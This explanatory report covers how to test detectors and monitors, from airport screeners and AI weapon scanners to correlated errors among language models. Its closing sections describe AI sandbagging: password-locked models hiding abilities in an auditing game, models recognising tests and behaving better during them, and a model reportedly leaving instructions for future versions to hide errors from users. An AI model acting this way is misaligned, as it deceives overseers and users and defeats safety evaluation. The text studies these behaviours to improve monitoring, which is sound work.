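People seem to search differently when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they become less willing to report a target, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer objects in each image. Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports it in professionals too.

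People watching cameras also miss rare threats. In an experiment described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people monitoring several simulated video feeds missed about 45% of the threats when only two occurred in two hours. So even a conscientious guard who watches the original footage to catch an AI monitor's misses may be a weak backup.

Researchers have had little success with remedies. One team tried seven, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms.

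*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets work as well when spread out. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary images contained one. Scattering 50 planted targets at random among 250 ordinary images improved detection in the ordinary ones. A single burst of 50 extra images, about half of them with a target, helped about as much. False alarms stayed rare in both cases.

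In their next experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, participants got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them examine more of the image.

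If the same holds at airports, threat image projection makes screeners better at finding the kinds of threat in its library, so their hit rate overstates how well they would detect a new kind of weapon. Because real threats are so rare, the hit rate would also overstate how well screeners would do if the airport stopped planting threats and they no longer expected to be tested.

Planted cases may not be a substitute for a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases in simulated breast screening did not give higher sensitivity than double reading.

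### How to design a planted test

The experience of airports, and of the other monitors discussed so far, suggests five requirements:

- The planted event should look like a real one. Otherwise the test measures how well people or software notice something odd.
- The people under test should not know when it is coming, or they will pay more attention than usual.
- The tests should cover the range of real conditions, such as different weapons, lighting, crowds and times of day. They should include the conditions in which the detector seems most likely to fail.
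- The system under test should have no other way to tell the event from a real one. For a screener, a giveaway might be a short delay while the computer adds the image. For an AI detector, it might be faint traces of editing that no person would see. A later section deals with AI models that recognise tests.
- The operators must be able to remove the event afterwards from every screen and record. The simulated attack that reached American command posts in 1979 shows the danger of failing to do so. A planted event left in the records could also distort later statistics or end up in training data.

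Suppose a school district plants 300 events that meet these requirements, and its AI detector catches all of them. By the 3/*n* bound, this supports a sensitivity of at least 99% with 95% confidence, but only for events like those planted. If every test involved a handgun in a bright, empty corridor, the result would provide no evidence about the detector's sensitivity in a crowded cafeteria.

These requirements can conflict. Someone walking through a school with a replica gun would test the cameras as well as the software, but could cause panic or an armed police response. The organisers would have to warn the police and probably wait until the students had gone home, when the building looks different. Adding images of guns to recorded footage is safe, and the footage can come from a busy school day, but this method cannot show whether the cameras would have had a clear view of a real gun.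 A district could run hundreds of tests on recorded footage and a few staged ones in the building.

### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a deceptive advertising case against the company. According to the FTC, Evolv had claimed that its AI scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

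The FTC alleged that Evolv lacked adequate support for these claims. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of students set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have had to check about 500 of them needlessly every morning. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, but warned that scanners would still miss some knives, false alarms would increase and schools might need more staff.

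Every threshold involves this tradeoff, and AI had not removed it. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the complaint's statement that the scanners detect only metal objects, whatever the company calls them.

For the human check, staff inspected people the scanner had flagged. They could clear a student with a laptop, but had no reason to stop one whose knife had not set off an alarm. This made the claim about labour costs especially risky, because a school that believed it might have cut the staff who could have noticed a problem without an alarm.

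Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, their staffing needs or the results of any testing, but it does not set a minimum sensitivity. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

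### The New York subway pilot

Evolv's scanners also went into the New York subway for 30 days in 2024. Mayor Eric Adams called them "good technology" at the launch, as reported in ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. Lilley (2024), in *AI-powered weapon scanners fail pilot program in New York City subways*, gives the police department's counts:

| Result at 20 stations | Number |
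|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

The false-alarm rate was about 4%. Scanning everyone at a station with 20,000 passengers a day would produce about 860 false alarms daily. If all 12 knives count as correct detections, they made up about 9% of alarms. But police would not say whether the knives were illegal or tools that passengers may carry, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

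The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The police replied that there had been no shootings at the pilot stations, and the mayor's office argued that the scanners deterred people from bringing guns, amNewYork reported.

The counts are not enough to tell whether the scanners can find guns. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be about a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one, in which case even a perfect scanner would have found nothing. The absence of shootings is equally weak evidence, because shootings at any 20 stations are rare in a given month. Without planted tests, a pilot of this size could measure very little besides false alarms.

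### Nashville, January 2025

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another and then killed himself. The school had an AI gun-detection system from Omnilert, which did not detect his handgun.

Omnilert's software searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns. The company advertises "reliable, 24/7 monitoring" and says its software recognises a weapon in a fraction of a second and its staff can confirm it in as little as three seconds. These figures cover only what happens after a camera has a clear view of a gun.

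The district and the company gave different explanations for the miss. District officials said the student was too far from the cameras, according to CNN's Musa. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible from the cameras and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". The difference matters for fixing the problem, because better software might recognise a distant gun but could not recognise one that no camera showed.

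For the students, either explanation amounts to a miss. Sensitivity should be measured for the whole installation, including where the cameras are and what they can see. Fraser's defence may be accurate about the software, but it also means that testing the software alone would not have revealed the weakness. The human reviewers could not have caught the miss either, since they see only what the software flags.

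The system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived later, which shows that it was working, at least by then, and could recognise some guns in some places. These detections are roughly equivalent to a few planted tests under easy conditions.

In 2026, a student wounded by the gunman sued Omnilert and the system's installer, according to Landymore in *Futurism*. The student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has ruled on the allegation.

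### Baltimore County, October 2025

The false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland shows the opposite error, and also how a human check can work and still fail to stop the response. Baltimore County's schools had connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the timeline for the evening of 20 October:

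1. At 7:04 p.m., an alert went out about Taki Allen, a student who was holding a bag of crisps while he waited for a lift home. Omnilert's own reviewers had looked at the image and forwarded it.
2. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
3. At 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
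4. At 7:23, the first officers arrived. They pointed guns at Allen and three friends, then handcuffed and searched them.

The principal had not seen the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, showing all alerts in the same app, and training staff twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

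Under the district's procedure, police should have come only if the software raised an alert and the safety office confirmed it. Everyone else received alerts only for information. In practice, any recipient could start a police response, so each additional one added a way to bypass the safety office's check. A cancellation should have been visible on the image, and the dispatcher should have had to ask the safety office before sending armed officers.

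Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed". After the students sued in November 2026, the company apologised to them in a statement to WMAR-2 News, a local television station. The station's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* quotes Omnilert as saying it sends anything that could be a gun to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That threshold is defensible if an alert only leads someone to check a screen, but much harder to defend if it can bring police with drawn guns.

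The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general's findings were more specific. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they passed on to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so 99% is not exactly the share of mistakes. Together, the two percentages imply that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original detections required a police call.

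The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day in the county. With 7,000 cameras, that is about one per camera every 19 months, a very low error rate that still produced a steady stream of alerts for the district. Like the volunteers in the experiments on rare targets, Omnilert's reviewers reject almost everything they see, and may become more likely to reject a real gun. The company could measure this by planting alerts that show real guns among the ones they review.

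According to the complaint, the software gave the crisps a 90% probability of being a gun. Like the sepsis scores discussed earlier, such a score needs to be checked against local results before anyone treats it as a probability.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. But software that ignores race could still make more errors with darker hands or in certain light, and investigators could find out only by comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The finding also does not cover the decisions of the people who acted on the alert.

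### What remains when the detector fails

Public money is helping to spread these systems. Kansas runs a grant programme for gun detection through its attorney general's office, and ZeroEyes (2026), another supplier, announced in August that a Kansas district had used a grant to buy its software. Omnilert (2026) reported a sale to an Ohio school that had also received a state security grant. With both suppliers, people review the images before an alert goes out. A state that pays for detectors could require planted tests on each school's own cameras as a condition of the grant.

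Successful detections don't remove the need for such tests. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. That is useful evidence that camera software can find guns, but nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity without knowing how many guns it missed.

Suppliers now describe gun detection as one layer among several. Fraser said in June 2026 that school safety "is not about one product or one single measure". The Kansas district also has secured entrances, door badges and a police officer. Baltimore County has safety assistants, entrance vestibules and a separate weapons-detection system.

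These layers protect against different threats. A locked outer door can delay a stranger, but would not have stopped the Nashville gunman if he had arrived with the other students. Staff may notice a student behaving strangely before any weapon is visible. Random searches, which one Maryland county increased after finding guns at a school, do not depend on a camera's clear view, but they reach only a few students.

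Reports from students can provide the earliest warning. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) describes an app in Talbot County, Maryland, that lets students, staff and neighbours report suspicious things they have seen online. Each report reaches the sheriff's office, the schools and social services within about two seconds. These reports are independent of the cameras, but they depend on someone knowing about the danger and being willing to report it. They can also be false alarms, so recipients need a way to check them before sending armed officers.

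Some of the other layers may depend on the detector without anyone noticing. Omnilert's software can lock doors, sound alarms and call the police once it confirms a gun. If a school relies on that automatic response and the detector misses a gun, the doors stay unlocked and the police are not called. Staff need a way to lock the doors and call for help that does not go through the software, and they need to practise using it.

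## Programs and AI models that fail together

A second detector helps only by catching events the first one misses. In the Danish screening data, two radiologists missed about twice as many cancers as two independent readers of equal skill would have. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped separately written programs would fail independently. Their experimental results, and the mathematics that explained them, also apply to pairs of sensors and to AI models that check each other.

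### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification. A computer runs all of them on the same input and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200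 random test cases, which differed between programs so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

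Programs written 3,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

Some of the students made the same mistakes in their programs. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points were on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. When they asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

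Voting still helped. The average program failed on one input in 1,400, while the average group of three failed on one in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one in 900,000. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that it had used students on a small class project, with too little testing and no disciplined development process. In their own later experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

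In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, not coincident failures. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and this had happened often in Knight and Leveson's data. They added that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program's failures coincided with those of a program written by a student who had none.

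The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's view came from a third experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. This largely settles whether separately written programs fail independently, at least for small programs written mostly by students. It does not show that N-version programming is useless, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it was.

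It is less clear whether writing separate versions of a program is worthwhile. Airbus used separately written software in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), keeping the teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, and that contact helps to catch errors in the requirements. This is a good reason, since the software-related aircraft accidents mentioned earlier came from wrong or missing requirements, which every version would have shared.

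### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Of all the programs that people might write for a task, let θ(*x*) be the share that would fail on input *x*, which measures how difficult the input is. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input.

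Now choose two programs separately. On a given input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)², because the failure of one has no influence on the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The second step follows from the definition of variance, which is E[θ²] − *p*². A variance is never negative, so the chance that both fail is at least *p*². It equals *p*² only if every input is equally difficult.

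In each row of this table, one program fails on 1% of inputs on average.

| Where programs fail | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of programs fail on every input | 0.01% | the same |
| 10% of programs fail on a tenth of inputs, none on the rest | 0.1% | 10 times higher |
| All programs fail on the same 1% of inputs, none on the rest | 1% | 100 times higher |

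In the last row, a second program adds nothing. In the middle row, if one program fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 1% to 10%, because the failure is a sign that the input is difficult.

The same reasoning applies to radiologists looking for tumours. A faint tumour is difficult for most radiologists to see, which helps to explain why two of them miss so many of the same ones. However, the formula cannot predict how a new pair of detectors will perform. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating how difficult each input is would take many separately developed versions of a program, and a real project has only two or three.

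### Making detectors differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when developers deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficult inputs. With methods A and B,

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If A always fails on a certain 1% of inputs and B on a different 1%, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

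Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Still, if two methods are equally reliable, a pair that uses both should on average fail together less often than a pair that uses only one. This advantage can disappear if the second method is much less reliable than the first.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design physical safety equipment usually summarise shared failures in a single number. The beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the share of one channel's failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give a formula for two identical channels, either of which is enough to do the job. The chance that both are out of action when needed is on average about

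[(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. The first term covers separate failures and the second covers shared ones.

Suppose a smoke detector develops a hidden fault at a rate of 2% a year, and the warehouse owner tests it annually. It will be out of action 1% of the time on average. If two such detectors had no shared causes of failure, both would be out of action at once about 0.013% of the time. If 5% of faults came from shared causes (a β of 5%), that would rise to 0.06%, with shared causes accounting for about four fifths of it. A third detector of the same kind would hardly help, because in this model a shared cause disables every detector.

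The right value of β is hard to find. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions that gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and many of the questions are ambiguous.

The nuclear industry uses records of real failures instead. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.1% of failure events in motor-driven pumps disable two pumps together. For failures with environmental causes, such as heat or debris, the share is about 3.5%. These estimates are becoming harder to make because common-cause failures in the US database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The NRC has asked the same laboratory to explore whether operating records could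 provide similar figures for digital control systems.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

Developers of automated cars face the testing problem described earlier for aircraft. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain how ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars that interpret their surroundings, sets a test target for automatic emergency braking. Engineers calculate the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions, and the system must not brake without cause more often than once per that distance. The same approach requires impractically long test drives for more automated cars. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the driving and found serious gaps in all of them.

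Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, promotes a design it calls "True Redundancy." One channel detects obstacles using only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mobileye has argued that this design greatly reduces the testing needed.

Suppose the car may miss a dangerous obstacle in no more than one of every 100 million hours of driving. By the 3/*n* bound, testing this directly would take about 300 million hours without a miss. But if each channel misses one in no more than one of every 10,000 hours, and the two are independent, both will miss in the same hour no more than once in 100 million hours. Engineers could demonstrate each channel's rate in about 30,000 hours, one ten-thousandth of the time.

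That saving requires the two channels to fail independently. If 1% of the camera channel's failures also affect the other channel, both fail in one hour in a million, 100 times the target rate. The lowest value the IEC 61508 checklist gives for sensors is 1%.

The channels use different physical effects, as dual phenomenology requires in missile warning. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, but heavy snow can interfere with both cameras and lidar. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument about varying difficulty to hardware, with operating environments in place of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that different sensors reduce shared physical failures but do not rule out shared design faults in the software that processes their data. For example, if developers trained both channels on recordings with no overturned lorries, both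 might fail to recognise one.

Checking directly for independence would take as long as testing the whole system. If the channels are independent, the other channel still fails only about one time in 10,000 when the camera channel fails. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 camera failures, with the other channel working each time. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 300 million hours. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software when the required reliability is extremely high.

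Engineers can still test a weaker claim by provoking failures. They can drive in fog, snow and low sun, cover the sensors with dirt, place unusual obstacles on a test track and record what each channel detects. If the camera channel failed 300 times and the other channel worked every time, the other channel would probably fail in fewer than 1% of the camera channel's failures, at least for failures of those kinds. Combined with the camera channel's own failure rate, this would support a claim of about one joint failure in a million hours. That is much better than either channel alone, but still 100 times the target rate.

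Letting either channel trigger the brakes also produces more false alarms, which can cause the rear-end collisions that the standard addresses.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Operators can also easily have several models monitor the same data. How much the extra programs or models help depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

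*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, even though neither company had publicly described any connection between them. An organisation that buys monitors from two suppliers may therefore get much less diversity than it expects.

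Errors overlapped more between models that shared characteristics, such as a developer, and also between more accurate models. The second finding suggests that better models will not necessarily make better backups for each other. It fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because as models improve, their remaining errors are increasingly on the hardest questions. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since two good models that agree on the true answer would both be marked wrong. The measured characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in overlap, so comparing models' characteristics cannot replace testing the models together.

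A smaller comparison shows that shared mistakes can look like confident answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models from Anthropic answered 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually gave it consistently when asked again. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant, but the results don't support treating agreement between different companies' models as proof that an answer is correct.

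*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right on 99.6%. The 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared errors than the poor voting result, which weak models may partly explain, since a majority can outvote the best model even when errors are independent.

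On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A single correct model doesn't help a voting system, which has no way to tell which model is correct, but it can help a monitoring system in which any one model can raise the alarm. Such a system also has to handle the false alarms from all 15 models.

### When one model judges another

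Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another's output, but shared errors weaken this check. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions incorrectly, and the judge, answering by itself, would get 60 of them wrong too. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 87% of those 60, as in the Colombian test, the judge is likely to approve about 52 of the 100 errors. It will also give the highest marks to models whose mistakes most resemble its own. Giving the judge the text of the relevant law would probably help more than adding a second judge that makes the same mistakes.

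Models can also fail together because one influences another. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one failure leads to the next. AI monitors could fail this way if each sees the others' output before reporting, because a monitor that lets something through may make the others more likely to do the same.

An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the monitors from communicating until each has reported. That would not stop several copies of one model from sandbagging, because they could behave alike without any contact.

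### An imperfect AI as a second check on people

People and AI models have some different weaknesses, so an AI that is not good enough to work alone may still be a useful second check. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responding to a benchmark that judged AI models unsafe for use in laboratories because they recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. A model does not get tired on a night shift or grow used to a danger after months of routine work. Radpour calculates that if a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, together they miss 6%. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, adding the AI would cut the share missed from 50% to 15%.

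These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, so they assume independence. Without that assumption, the researcher and the AI could together miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of the hazards. At the upper end, the AI finds none of the hazards that the researcher missed. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is better evidence because it measured people and AI working together.

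The argument is a good reason to test the combination before rejecting the AI. It is weaker when the human and the AI have difficulty with the same events, such as a hazard that leaves no visible sign. Radpour accepts that the danger is greatest when people defer to wrong AI output, since automation bias makes their errors follow the AI's. He treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, but the hospital and school cases show that they can exhaust staff or bring armed police. A laboratory could limit deference by having the researcher write down the hazards before seeing the AI's list.

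### Measuring joint failure

The most direct way to measure how often two detectors fail together is to run both on the same events and count the events that both miss. Suppose a warehouse owner plants 2,000 artificial fires in recorded footage, and two camera systems miss 100 each. If their misses were independent, both systems would miss about five of the same fires. If they both miss 20, the pair misses 1% of fires, four times as many as expected. Sorting those 20 by lighting, distance and type of fire might show that most were in dim light. If so, better lamps could help more than a third camera system.

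Tests of language models also need to record which wrong answer each model gave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets out a suitable measure:

shared-error rate = (both wrong with the same answer) ÷ (at least one wrong)

If two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 12 of those questions are the same, at least one model is wrong on 28 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of the 12, the rate of matching errors is 9 ÷ 28, or 32%. With independent errors, both would be wrong on about four questions and at least one on about 36. If half of those shared errors had the same answer, the rate would be only about 6%. The measure compares the observed rate with an expected rate calculated this way, using other models to estimate how often wrong answers match.

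If either of two detectors can raise the alarm, the pair misses no more events than the better detector would alone. This limit holds whether or not the detectors fail independently, so an organisation can rely on it when events are too rare to measure how often both fail. If one system catches 99% of fires and another catches 95%, the owner can claim 99% for the pair, and should claim more only after measuring how many fires both miss.

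A list of what the detectors share can show where to look for that overlap. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples include software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. For AI monitors, the list should also cover the underlying model, the training data and the people who labelled it. The organisation should check the list and repeat the joint test after every update, because a supplier might replace one product's model with the model the other product already uses, and each product could still pass its own test.

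## Testing whether an AI system does its best

Joint tests with planted fires predict performance in service only if the detectors respond to real fires the same way. Smoke detectors can be expected to do so, but a capable AI model may recognise the test, do well on it, and then deliberately hold back in service. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI monitor therefore needs evidence that it does its best in service, as well as a detection score.

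Most research on sandbagging looks at models that deliberately score low in tests. AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and add safeguards if a model scores high, so a model that hid its abilities could go into use without them. A sandbagging monitor would instead score high in tests and perform poorly in service. The research is still relevant, because in both cases performance depends on something besides ability. But testers who distrust a low score can try to raise it, whereas the user of a monitor with an excellent score has no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

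### Four explanations for a miss

Suppose an AI model watching the warehouse cameras does not report a planted fire.

| Explanation | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The model cannot recognise flames through smoke | It misses such fires under all conditions |
| Misunderstanding | It takes the instruction "ignore welding" to cover any flame near a workbench | Clearer instructions solve the problem |
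| Refusal | It declines to analyse footage of an injured person | It usually states that it is declining |
| Sandbagging | It recognises the fire and does not report it | It reports the same fire under other conditions |

These signs are not conclusive, and the categories are not always distinct. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model to stop refusing may remove only the open refusals and leave it underperforming quietly. A model can also sandbag without having formed a plan of its own, for example if a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability hides it instead, or if a dishonest developer trains the model to fool its evaluators.

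### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how well people can detect sandbagging. They set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The first team further trained freely available models to produce five for the contest, two of which sandbagged. These two performed worse than they could unless their input contained a "password", which might be a string of symbols or a small detail of formatting. The password let the team prove that the models still had the ability.

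The second team audited the models. They did not know how the first team had trained them, but they had the complete models, the test results and a small honest model for comparison. They had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First round | Second round |
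|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors' answer counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model. They got one of the five right in the first round and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. After the first round, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for use. The scoring rules probably pushed them towards extreme probabilities, but that does not explain why they trusted the wrong model.

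In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors had identified one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but enough to show that careful people with complete access to a model can miss sandbagging.

### What questioning, internal measurements and training can show

The auditors relied heavily on reading the models' answers. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked like those of the weaker model it imitated. But they found Yew's behaviour suspicious, even though it was a padded copy of the honest model they were using for comparison, partly because they expected a larger model to do better.

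Questioning the models did not help much either, because the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models did. The auditors also varied the instructions, hoping a sandbagger's scores would jump. But some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised a score. An improvement after new instructions shows that the earlier score was too low, but not whether the model was sandbagging.

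Internal measurements did somewhat better. A probe is a simple formula that measures a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it works. The auditors built probes from examples in which they told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The readings were high for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also produced high readings, and the readings for Oak did not rise when it was sandbagging. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them, so they disregarded what turned out to be their best evidence against Cedar.

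Further training worked best. The auditors trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and then retested it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. The researchers tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so a jump after training can exaggerate how much a model was withholding.

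Honest models can improve too. For example, Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models became nearly perfect by copying the winning moves in the example, which worked because the opponent always replied the same way.

If one model in 100 sandbags, and a training test exposes every sandbagger but also flags 10% of honest models, only about 9% of the models it flags will be sandbaggers. These false positives matter if the developer discards flagged models, but much less if the developer keeps the version improved by the training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any.

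The remedy is harder to apply to monitors. Training on one task also improved Cedar on others, but it did not expose Oak, which held back on only one kind of task. A supplier would therefore need correct examples of the events that the monitor might not report, and nobody knows in advance which events those are. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with passwords may respond to training more easily than models that sandbag for other reasons.

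### Models that notice they are being tested

Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models behaved differently during tests and adjusted their performance to resemble that of weaker models. This can undermine safety measurements. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes training two models not to withhold or distort information relevant to their tasks. In tests, the rate at which one model did this fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could explain part of the drop.

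If the training had taught the model only to recognise 97% of the tests and behave well in those, the measured rate would still have fallen from 13% to about 0.4%, even though the model behaved no better in actual use. This is an extreme case, but the two test scores alone are not enough to rule it out.

Concealment has also appeared during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

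### A safety case built on inability

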